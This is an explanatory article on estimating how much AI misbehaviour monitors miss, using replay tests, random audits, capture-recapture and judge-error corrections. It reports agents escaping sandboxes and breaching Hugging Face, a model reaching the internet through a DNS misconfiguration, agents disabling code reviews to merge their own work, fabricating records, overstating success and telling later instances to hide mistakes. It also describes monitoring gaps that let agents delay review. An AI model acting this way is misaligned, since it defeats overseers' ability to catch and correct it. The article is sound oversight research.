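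Past incidents involve real misbehaviour, but only what someone noticed. They tend to be harmful or conspicuous, and developers have often adjusted the monitor in response to them. Cases from ordinary use come closest to what the monitor will face, but which cases the developer finds also depends on the search method. Sheahan uses reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of misbehaviour. This can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for, but a user is more likely to complain about a deleted file than about a slightly weakened encryption setting. A company's internal traffic may also be unrepresentative of other users, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own, which reflects the work of researchers.

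OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. These agents change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This search can add types of failure that the test set lacked, but it can't show how much weight to give each type, because how often an auditor elicits a failure depends on where it looks.

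OpenAI also tries to make tests more like real use by taking de-identified conversations and having other models continue them. In agentic tasks, a separate language model simulates what the tools return. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial.

Positives from any source are misleading if they are in the test set because a monitor had already found them. In the company's comparison of its current monitor with a cheaper version, the cheaper version flagged 128 of the 200 positives, and the current one flagged 122 of those. If the company had used the cheaper version to collect its positives, it would have measured a recall of 95% for the current one. If its red team had kept only the cases that the cheaper version missed, it would have measured 25% (18 of 72). A developer who reports recall should therefore say how each positive got into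 the test set and give a separate figure for each source.

Tuning a monitor on the same kind of material used to test it introduces another bias. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. According to Diario TI, monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two sister models, but OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

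### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

A developer can also run its current monitor on the record of a past incident. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes such tests, the best-known of which uses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the agents' activity with its new safeguards, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point.

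This is good evidence that the current system detects that behaviour early enough for people to step in. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in the original evaluations, so the comparison is between an early alert and no alert. But this is only one event, and catching one event out of one gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on recall of just 5%.

The incident counts as one cluster however many agents took part, because they shared a message board and a plan. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other and 700 of them took part in the attack. Having so many agents also makes an alert more likely. If a monitor independently flagged each of 700 trajectories with a probability of only 1%, it would raise at least one alarm 99.9% of the time. Fewer agents were presumably active in the first half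 hour, but an alert about the event is still weak evidence about recall on a single trajectory.

OpenAI also knew what it was looking for, because the replay tested the system on the incident that had prompted the changes to it. That is a weaker test than an incident nobody had seen. OpenAI's August account of the changes says its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and inference runs with tools, and that it had since revised and expanded the approach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists monitoring as one of four pillars of its plan to prevent a similar incident. Diario TI points out that the reconstruction is OpenAI's own and that nobody has published an independent validation.

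A replay of bad behaviour also gives no false-positive rate. And because it supplies the monitor with the transcripts, it can't reveal traffic that the monitor would never have received. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system and found that about 10% of the coding traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The incident became known partly because the agents used one internal service so heavily that it went down, which led to a security investigation. Quieter incidents are less likely to be available for replay.

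OpenAI's monitors caught a different escape live in September. A model in training had used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The catch shows that the monitors and responders worked together on an unrehearsed event. It doesn't help estimate recall, because a September escape that the monitors missed might still be unknown.

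### Positives defined by a planted cause

When a test includes a hint to a wrong answer, a single response can't show whether the hint caused that answer, so the developer must compare runs with and without the hint. In the earlier example, the model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 15 of 100 without it, so the hint caused at least 45 of the 60 answers, or 75%. The true number can be higher, because the hint may also have turned the model away from that answer in some runs.

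The monitor flags 36 of the 60 answers. The usual g-mean² calculation counts all 36 among the 45 caused answers, which gives the recall of 80%. But if the monitor flagged all 15 of the other answers, only 21 of its flags are on caused answers, and recall is 21/45, or 47%. The data are compatible with any recall between these two values.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that these are general limits. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint, where p₁ is the higher, let R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and let t be the share of hinted answers, in runs with the hint, that the monitor flags. Then

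(t + R − 1)/R ≤ causal recall ≤ t/R,

with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper never above 1. Causal recall is the monitor's recall on answers that occur with the hint but would not have occurred without it. Fu and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

The proof requires that the two groups of runs differ only in the hint. The model, its settings, the way answers are checked and the monitor must stay the same, and each run must start afresh. The hint doesn't have to push every run in the same direction. The proof leaves out cases where the hint affected the reasoning but not the answer.

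More runs don't close the gap between the limits. Unless one of the limits reaches 0 or 1, the gap equals p₀/(p₁ − p₀), which is 33 percentage points here. A developer can narrow the gap by choosing problems on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer on its own. If that happened in 5% of runs instead of 15%, and nothing else changed, the limits would be 56% and 65%. If it never happened, both limits would be 60%.

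The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, and scores based on either limit generally rose. But for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on logic problems with an answer cue, one training method raised the upper-limit score by 12.45 points and lowered the lower-limit score by 6.22. A change in R alone can move the two scores in opposite directions. If the monitor still flags 60% of hinted answers but R falls from 75% to 60%, the upper limit rises from 80% to 100% and the lower limit falls from 47% to 33%.

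Developers usually discard problems on which the hint has no effect. They need to select problems using separate runs from the ones they use to count the answers the hint caused, because otherwise chance differences inflate the count. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, and the model attempts each one ten times with the hint and ten times without. On 900 of them the hint has no effect, and the model gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs either way. The developer keeps every problem where that answer appears at least three more times with the hint than without. About 8% of the 900, or some 70 problems, pass by chance. If the developer counts from the same runs, the hint will appear to have caused at least 210 answers on these problems, when it actually caused none.

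Now suppose the other 100 problems all pass the filter and contain 500 answers that the hint really caused. If the monitor catches 400 of them, its recall is 80%. But if the developer scores the monitor on the runs used for filtering, the 210 nonexistent cases count as misses, and recall appears to be at most 400/710, or 56%. On fresh runs, the hint's apparent effect on those 70 problems averages zero, so the false cases cancel out when the developer pools the counts. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate samples for filtering and scoring.

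### Testing on a second benchmark

The weighted average relies on recall for each type staying the same outside the test. Abbasi and colleagues tested something close to this by training detectors on synthetic trajectories from one benchmark, AgentDrift, and using them to score recorded runs from another, AgentDojo. None of the detectors ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on separate user tasks within AgentDojo. A detector can therefore separate runs this well within one benchmark by using features that don't exist elsewhere.

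The experiment can't show which difference caused the poor result, because moving from AgentDrift to AgentDojo changed the tools, the models that produced the traces, the attacks and the meaning of the label all at once. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the test traces contained none of those 7. GPT-4o alone had produced 81% of the hijacked traces. The traces did contain usable evidence, since the language-model monitor AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues had not trained on either benchmark, ranked AgentDojo traces well.

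Another experiment isolated the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time. This lowered tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test whose tool also appeared in training, without changing anything else. The ranking of detectors reversed when coverage fell below about 50%, so a developer who chose the best detector on familiar tools would have chosen a worse one for unfamiliar tools.

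One of the detectors represented every unknown tool by a special token, but that token never appeared in training because the training data contained no unknown tools. Replacing a random 20% of tool names with the token during training removed the reversal for this detector. A similar change to a logistic regression turned its reversal into a near tie. Testing the detectors on tasks that weren't in the training data had lowered their performance only slightly, so a test with new tasks but familiar tools would not have revealed the problem.

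The invented company can measure tool coverage in live traffic without labels by counting how many tool calls use tools that appeared in its monitor's training data. It can also hold back all runs of one template while it trains the monitor or revises the monitor's prompt, test on that template, and repeat this for each of the ten templates. This estimates recall on a new template by the same red team, which is more relevant to live traffic than recall on templates the developers already know.

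### Types missing from the test

Nobody can measure recall on a type of misbehaviour that has never appeared. Under some conditions, though, a developer can estimate how common such types are in total. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting species and words, puts the probability that the next case will be of a new type at

N₁/n,

where n is the number of cases and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them. To see why, remove one case at random and ask whether its type still occurs among the rest. It is missing exactly when that case was the only one of its type, and the share of such cases is N₁/n.

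Suppose the company has 40 positives drawn at random from live traffic. At its base rate, it would have to go through about 400,000 trajectories to get them. The positives fall into 12 types, of which six occur once and three occur twice. The estimated share of positives that belong to unseen types is 6/40, or 15%. If recall on the known types is 55%, overall recall is between 47%, if the monitor catches none of the positives of unseen types, and 62%, if it catches all of them. An approximate 95% interval for the 15% estimate runs from almost zero to 31%.

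The estimate fails if the cases are not independent random draws. For the company's 200 red-team positives, the formula gives zero because the red team chose to run each of ten templates 20 times, so no template occurs only once. Adding 700 transcripts from one incident to the 40 live positives would cut the estimate from 15% to 0.8%, because the formula would count one incident as 700 independent draws. If the positives are cases the monitor flagged, the estimate covers only the types of misbehaviour that the monitor can flag.

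The result also depends on how finely the company divides misbehaviour into types, since narrower types mean that more of them appear only once. It applies only to the agent and the work that produced the 40 cases, because a new model may fail in new ways. It also measures how common unseen types are, not how much harm they do. If a particular type is absent from 40 random positives, the company can say with 95% confidence that it makes up less than about 7% of misbehaviour, but a type that rare, such as the theft of customer data, could still do serious harm.

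## Estimating missed cases in live traffic

The invented company can't learn from red-team positives alone how much real misbehaviour its monitor misses, so it also has to look at live traffic. In 30 days, its agent produces 3,000,000 trajectories and the monitor flags 3,000 of them. Reviewers read all 3,000 and judge 210 to be real misbehaviour. If the reviewers make no mistakes, precision is 7% and recall is 210 / (210 + M), where M is the number of positives among the 2,997,000 unflagged trajectories, which nobody has read.

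If M is 90, recall is 70%, but if M is 2,100, recall is only 9%. The reviewers would see the same 3,000 trajectories in both cases, so reading them more carefully wouldn't show which figure is right. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a general version of this for filters that select items from a large collection for later review, as a monitor does. It shows that labels from the selected items cannot put any useful limit on how much the filter missed, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so someone has to read a sample of what the filter left out.

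### A random sample of unflagged traffic

Let U be the number of unflagged trajectories and T the number of true alerts. If the company audits n randomly chosen unflagged trajectories and finds k positives, it estimates that

missed positives = U × k/n, and recall = T / (T + U × k/n).

If it audits 100,000 and finds 3 positives, it estimates 90 missed positives and a recall of 70%. The exact 95% interval for the share of positives gives a range of 19 to 263 missed positives, so recall could be anywhere from 44% to 92%. The audit would take five reviewers 1,000 working days.

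An audit of 3,000 is more realistic, although it would still double the reviewers' work. If 90 positives were missed, 91% of such audits would find none of them, and the formula would then give a recall of 100%. When an audit finds no misses, the company should instead report an upper limit on how many there could be. The 3/n rule, used above for a monitor that catches every test positive, gives a limit of about 3U/n, which here is about 2,990. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 210/3,200, or 6.6%.

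To show that recall is at least R, the number of audits needed, if none of them turns up a positive, is approximately

n = 3 × R/(1 − R) × U/T.

| Recall to be shown | Audits with no positive | Chance of finding none if recall is really 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14,000 | 65% |
| 50% | 43,000 | 27% |
| 70% | 100,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 385,000 | almost none |

Even a monitor with 70% recall would probably fail the 43,000-case audit for showing at least 50% recall, because one or two positives would usually turn up. The company could instead plan a larger audit of 206,000 cases, in which it could find up to 8 positives and still claim a recall of at least 50%. A monitor with 70% recall would pass that audit about 83% of the time.

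Cleverer sampling can't avoid most of this labelling without further assumptions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit that can reliably rule out M misses when there are none needs on the order of U/M labels from the unselected items. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item to label based on earlier labels and is given the labels for every selected item. A simple random sample comes within a constant factor of that minimum.

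Waiting for more traffic doesn't help either, because U and T grow in proportion. At 3,000 audits a month, the company would need more than 14 months to reach 43,000. Its agent and customers would change in that time, so the result would be an average over several versions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that changing users and tasks make models harder to compare.

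If reviewers read only some of the alerts, T is uncertain as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari handle this by sampling both flagged and unflagged traffic. The company can calculate a 97.5% lower limit for the true alerts and a 97.5% upper limit for the misses, then put both into the recall formula. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%, so the result is a 95% lower bound on recall. If reviewers had read 1,000 random alerts instead of 3,000 and found 70 positives, the lower limit would be about 165 true alerts and the upper limit about 3,680 misses. The bound on recall would then fall from 6.6% to 4.3%.

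The company also has to fix the threshold and the audit plan before anyone looks at the audit labels. If it finds two missed positives and lowers the threshold just enough to catch them, the same sample will appear to contain no misses. The company needs a new sample to check the new threshold. One sample can be used to check several thresholds if the company lists them in advance and uses a method designed for this.

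The sample must come from all traffic, including traffic that the monitor never received. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research found several ways OpenAI's earlier system failed to review an agent's work. The monitor ran only when the agent returned control to the user, so an agent that kept acting could put off review indefinitely. Two client-controlled request headers also switched off monitoring for new agents. An audit that sampled the monitor's own log would have missed such cases, so a company should sample server records instead.

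### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers have a similar problem when a court case requires them to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read. A search or classifier selects documents for review and discards the rest. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones to estimate elusion, the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

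Suppose a classifier has discarded 950,000 documents out of a million, and lawyers have found 8,000 relevant ones among the other 50,000. They read 3,000 discarded documents and find 6 relevant ones, an elusion of 0.2%. They estimate that the classifier missed 1,900 documents and that its recall is 81%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 92%. The monitoring company learned almost nothing from an audit of the same size because only about 1 in 10,000 of its trajectories are positives, whereas nearly 1% of the legal documents are relevant.

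Recall can be poor even when elusion is low. In one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, 1% of all items are relevant, and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the collection. This guarantees a recall of only 50%. The company's clean audit shows that at most 0.1% of its unflagged trajectories are positives, but that limit is about ten times the company's assumed base rate.

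Research on document review also supports using exact methods for these audits. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite earlier work showing that intervals for recall based on the normal approximation often miss the true value. They use exact binomial calculations, or hypergeometric ones when sampling without replacement from a fixed collection. Researchers who screen studies for systematic reviews use a hypergeometric test to decide when they have probably found enough of the relevant studies to stop.

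### Sampling high scores more heavily

Most of the positives that a good monitor misses should have scores just below the threshold, so the company can audit those trajectories at a higher rate. If it selects trajectory i with probability πᵢ, each positive it finds counts as 1/πᵢ positives. A positive chosen with a probability of 1 in 50 therefore stands for 50. The total,

estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the positives found,

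is right on average however the positives are spread, provided that every unflagged trajectory has some chance of selection. If the company selects each trajectory independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over all missed positives, including those it didn't find. The estimate is therefore most precise when the selection probability is highest where most of the positives are.

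For a fixed number of audits, the best probability is proportional to the square root of the expected share of positives at that score. The company could guess these shares from the scores of its red-team positives. Suppose there are 90 missed positives, spread as follows, and the company has 3,000 audits:

| Score | Unflagged trajectories | Missed positives | Audits | Weight of each positive found |
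|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | 30,000 | 60 | 455 | 66 |
| Middle | 267,000 | 20 | 783 | 341 |
| Low | 2,700,000 | 10 | 1,762 | 1,532 |

With uniform sampling, the estimated number of misses would have a standard deviation of 300. The weighted plan lowers it to about 160, which is still more than the 90 cases the company wants to count. To reduce the standard deviation to 30, the company would need about 79,000 audits with the weighted plan or 272,000 with uniform sampling.

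The saving depends on the monitor giving most of its missed positives fairly high scores. Suppose the 3,000 weighted audits found no misses. If the company made no assumption about where misses occur, it would have to allow for all of them having low scores. Only 1,762 audits covered that group, so up to about 4,590 misses would remain possible, compared with 2,990 for the uniform audit. The lower bound on recall would fall to 4.4%.

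A single positive with a low score would also have a large effect, adding 1,532 to the estimated misses and lowering the estimated recall to 12% or less. The company should not dismiss that positive as an outlier, since it may belong to a type of misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect at all. But the company would need to audit much more low-scoring traffic to find out whether there are about 1,500 such cases or only a few.

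### Review by a stronger model

The company can also have a stronger model, too expensive to run on all traffic, read a large random sample and pass suspicious trajectories to people. Let g be the share of unflagged trajectories in the sample, D the number of positives that people confirm, and s the stronger model's recall on positives that the monitor missed. Then

estimated misses = D / (g × s).

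Suppose the stronger model reads 300,000 unflagged trajectories, about a tenth of the total. If the monitor missed 90 positives, about 9 are in the sample. If the stronger model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, it flags about 7 of them and 1,500 harmless trajectories. People read those 1,507, which is about half the work of the 3,000 audits, and confirm 7. The estimate is 7 / (0.1 × 0.8), or about 87 misses, which puts the monitor's recall at about 71%.

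This works only if the company knows s. It could run the stronger model on the 60 red-team positives that its monitor missed, and if the model caught 48, s would be 80%. But those 60 cases come from a few scenarios and may not resemble the live misses. If the model caught only 20% of live misses, the company would usually confirm about 2 cases. It would still divide by 80%, and so estimate that 25 cases had been missed and that recall was almost 90%.

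People could check s by reading some of the 298,500 trajectories that the stronger model passed, but misses are even rarer there. If they read 1,500 and found none, nearly 600 positives could remain in the sample, and nearly 6,000 in the month's traffic. The stronger model reduces how much people have to read because the company accepts an assumption about the model's recall.

OpenAI uses random sampling in a similar way. In its October 2026 monitoring system, activation probes flag cases for a language-model reviewer. The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

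If later review confirmed 10 cases in that 5%, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed 200, with a 95% interval from about 96 to 368. This estimate would include only misses that the later layers catch, so measuring cases that the language-model reviewer also passes would require separate checks on a sample of passed traffic. The sample also catches a few cases directly. If the probes had a recall of 80%, sending 5% of their misses to the reviewer would raise the share of cases that reach it to 81%.

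Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The probes can't miss anything there, but the 5% sample gives no information about what the reviewer misses in this traffic, which OpenAI monitors most closely. OpenAI says it also audits current internal traffic to evaluate the system. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's account gives no numerical detection rates.

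External use is harder to audit. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged external cases to its human reviewers. Instead, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Without human labels, a company can't tell how many alerts are correct, so it can't measure precision, let alone recall. A monitor may also have less context when customers require that their data not be stored.

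### Capture-recapture with two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. A company can do the same with two ways of detecting misbehaviour. If the first finds n₁ positives, the second finds n₂ and both find the same n₁₂, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂, and recall of the first = n₁₂ / n₂.

Suppose a second monitor, running on the same month's traffic, finds 120 positives, of which 84 are among the first monitor's 210. The estimated total is 210 × 120 / 84 = 300, and the first monitor's estimated recall is 84/120, or 70%, with a Wilson interval of 61% to 77%. That interval is far narrower than the company could get from 3,000 random audits, and people have to read only what the two monitors flag. When the overlap is small, the company should instead estimate the total as (n₁ + 1)(n₂ +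 1)/(n₁₂ + 1) − 1, which is less biased and still works if the overlap is zero.

The calculation assumes that the first monitor is as likely to catch a positive that the second one found as any other positive. This assumption fails when the monitors tend to miss the same positives. Of the 200 red-team positives, the company's current monitor caught 140, its cheaper version caught 128, and both caught 122. From these counts, capture-recapture would estimate a total of 147 positives and a recall of 95% for the current monitor. The test actually contained 200 positives, and the current monitor's recall was 70%.

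In general, if the two monitors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and their outcomes have correlation φ, the method estimates the first monitor's recall as

r₁ + φ × √(r₁(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)/r₂).

A positive correlation between the monitors makes the estimated catch rate too high. A negative correlation makes it too low, and can arise if, for example, one monitor specialises in data theft and the other in cheating on tests. The company can't measure the correlation (φ) from the overlap, because that would require knowing how many positives both monitors missed, which is the number it is trying to estimate. Adding a third monitor lets the company test for some kinds of dependence between pairs, but positives that none of the three can detect still don't appear in the counts.

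The second source can be something other than a monitor, such as Sheahan's method of finding misbehaviour from users' responses. This method relies on different evidence from a monitor that reads an agent's actions, so the two may share fewer blind spots. Both are still more likely to catch conspicuous cases, so if the company treats the cases found from users' responses as a random sample of misbehaviour, it will probably overestimate its monitor's recall.

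OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in March 2026, when it described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If the reported cases were a random sample of all misbehaviour, the lower 95% limit for recall would be 74% with 10 cases and 94% with 50. But employees can only report what they notice, so neither limit covers misbehaviour that leaves no visible trace.

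OpenAI also said that it could not confidently measure false negatives. This is understandable, because it had escalated about 1,000 cases from tens of millions of trajectories. If there had been 20 million trajectories and all 1,000 escalations had been real, OpenAI would have had to audit about 60,000 random trajectories, and find no missed misbehaviour, to show that the monitor caught at least half of all misbehaviour.

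### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far we have assumed that whoever labels a trajectory is always right. Suppose the company's reviewers recognise 80% of the positives they read. If this rate is the same for flagged and unflagged trajectories, the recall estimate is unaffected, because the counts of true alerts and misses are too low by the same factor. But unflagged positives are probably subtler. If reviewers recognise 80% of flagged positives and 40% of unflagged ones, 210 observed true alerts mean about 263 real ones, and an estimate of 90 misses should be 225. Recall is then about 54%, compared with the 70% estimated from the reviewers' labels.

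Reviewers' false positives matter even more in a random audit. If 100,000 unflagged trajectories include 3 real positives, a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless trajectories as misbehaviour would add about 10 false positives. The company would count 13, estimate 390 misses and report a recall of 35%. It can mostly avoid this by having a second person reread each apparent positive, which takes little time because there are so few.

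If a language model labels the sample and nobody checks its labels, the company has to correct for the model's errors statistically. Let θ be the true share of positives, s the judge's recall and f its FPR. The judge flags a share p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that grade answers. Without correction, the share of answers the judge marks as right is too high when true accuracy is low and too low when true accuracy is high. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75%.

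Lee and colleagues estimate s and f by having people label a calibration set. This adds uncertainty, so the variance of the corrected estimate has three parts:

variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of cases judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known negatives and positives in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

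The correction works well when positives are common. Suppose a judge flags 14% of 1,000 sessions, with a recall of 80% measured on 100 positives and an FPR of 5% measured on 200 negatives. The corrected share is (14% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 12%, with an interval from about 7% to 17%. More than half of the variance comes from the known negatives, so adding more of them would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, about ten cases of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

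For the invented company, the correction fails. The true share of positives in unflagged traffic is 0.003% (90 in 2,997,000), while the stronger model's FPR is 0.5%. In a random sample, it would therefore flag 0.5024% of trajectories, and all but 0.0024 percentage points of that would be false alarms. The company has to subtract an FPR that it has only estimated:

| Estimated FPR of the judge | Corrected estimate of misses | Estimated recall |
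|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | about 1,970 | 10% |
| 0.50% | 90 | 70% |
| 0.55% | about −1,800 | impossible |

An FPR measured on 10,000 known negatives would have a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, so all three rows are plausible outcomes. The company would need almost 9 million known negatives, three times its monthly traffic, to bring the standard deviation of the estimated misses down to 90. Replacing a negative estimate with zero doesn't solve the problem, because recall would then appear to be 100%.

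Prediction-powered inference, a more recent approach, takes the judge's average label on a large sample and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a small random sample. Lee and colleagues point out that this can give lower variance, but it can be biased if the calibration data and the traffic differ. The Rogan-Gladen estimator stays accurate when the share of positives changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Neither method helps with very rare misbehaviour. With 3,000 human labels, the judge's false alarms alone would give the estimated number of misses a standard deviation of about 3,900.

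The company should therefore have people check every trajectory that the stronger model flags, as in the earlier design. The estimate then depends on the model's recall and on how often people wrongly confirm a false alarm, and the company no longer has to subtract the model's false positive rate.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

All these designs take much less work when misbehaviour is common, and some published rates are far above the company's 1 in 10,000. In 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and others from their own work. In the SWE-chat sessions, Claude found severe cases of agents evading monitoring or review in 1.9%, and severe cases of overstating success in 1.8%. One agent switched off the required reviews on a code repository, merged its own work and switched the reviews back on.

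These rates also depend on the judge's errors. If the judge had a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%, a raw rate of 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of 1.1%. With an FPR of 1.9%, the same raw rate would be consistent with no misbehaviour. The researchers had a second model argue against every severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. This should keep the FPR down but may also remove some real cases.

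The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries contained instructions for later instances to hide mistakes and invent missing data. The rate per trajectory may differ, because one trajectory can contain several summaries. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases it disclosed were examples and did not measure how often its models misbehave.

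OpenAI escalated at most about 1 in 10,000 trajectories in March. This doesn't contradict the rates near 2%, because the traffic, the review units and the definitions of misbehaviour all differ. An escalation rate also excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

If 2% of the invented company's trajectories were positives, it would have 60,000 positives a month. Its reviewers could read only 3,000 alerts, so recall could not exceed 5%. A random audit of 3,000 unflagged trajectories would find about 57 positives, enough to estimate the number of misses to within roughly a quarter. The company could then narrow its definition to the most harmful cases, which its reviewers would have time to read. But it would again need a very large audit to estimate how many of those cases it missed.
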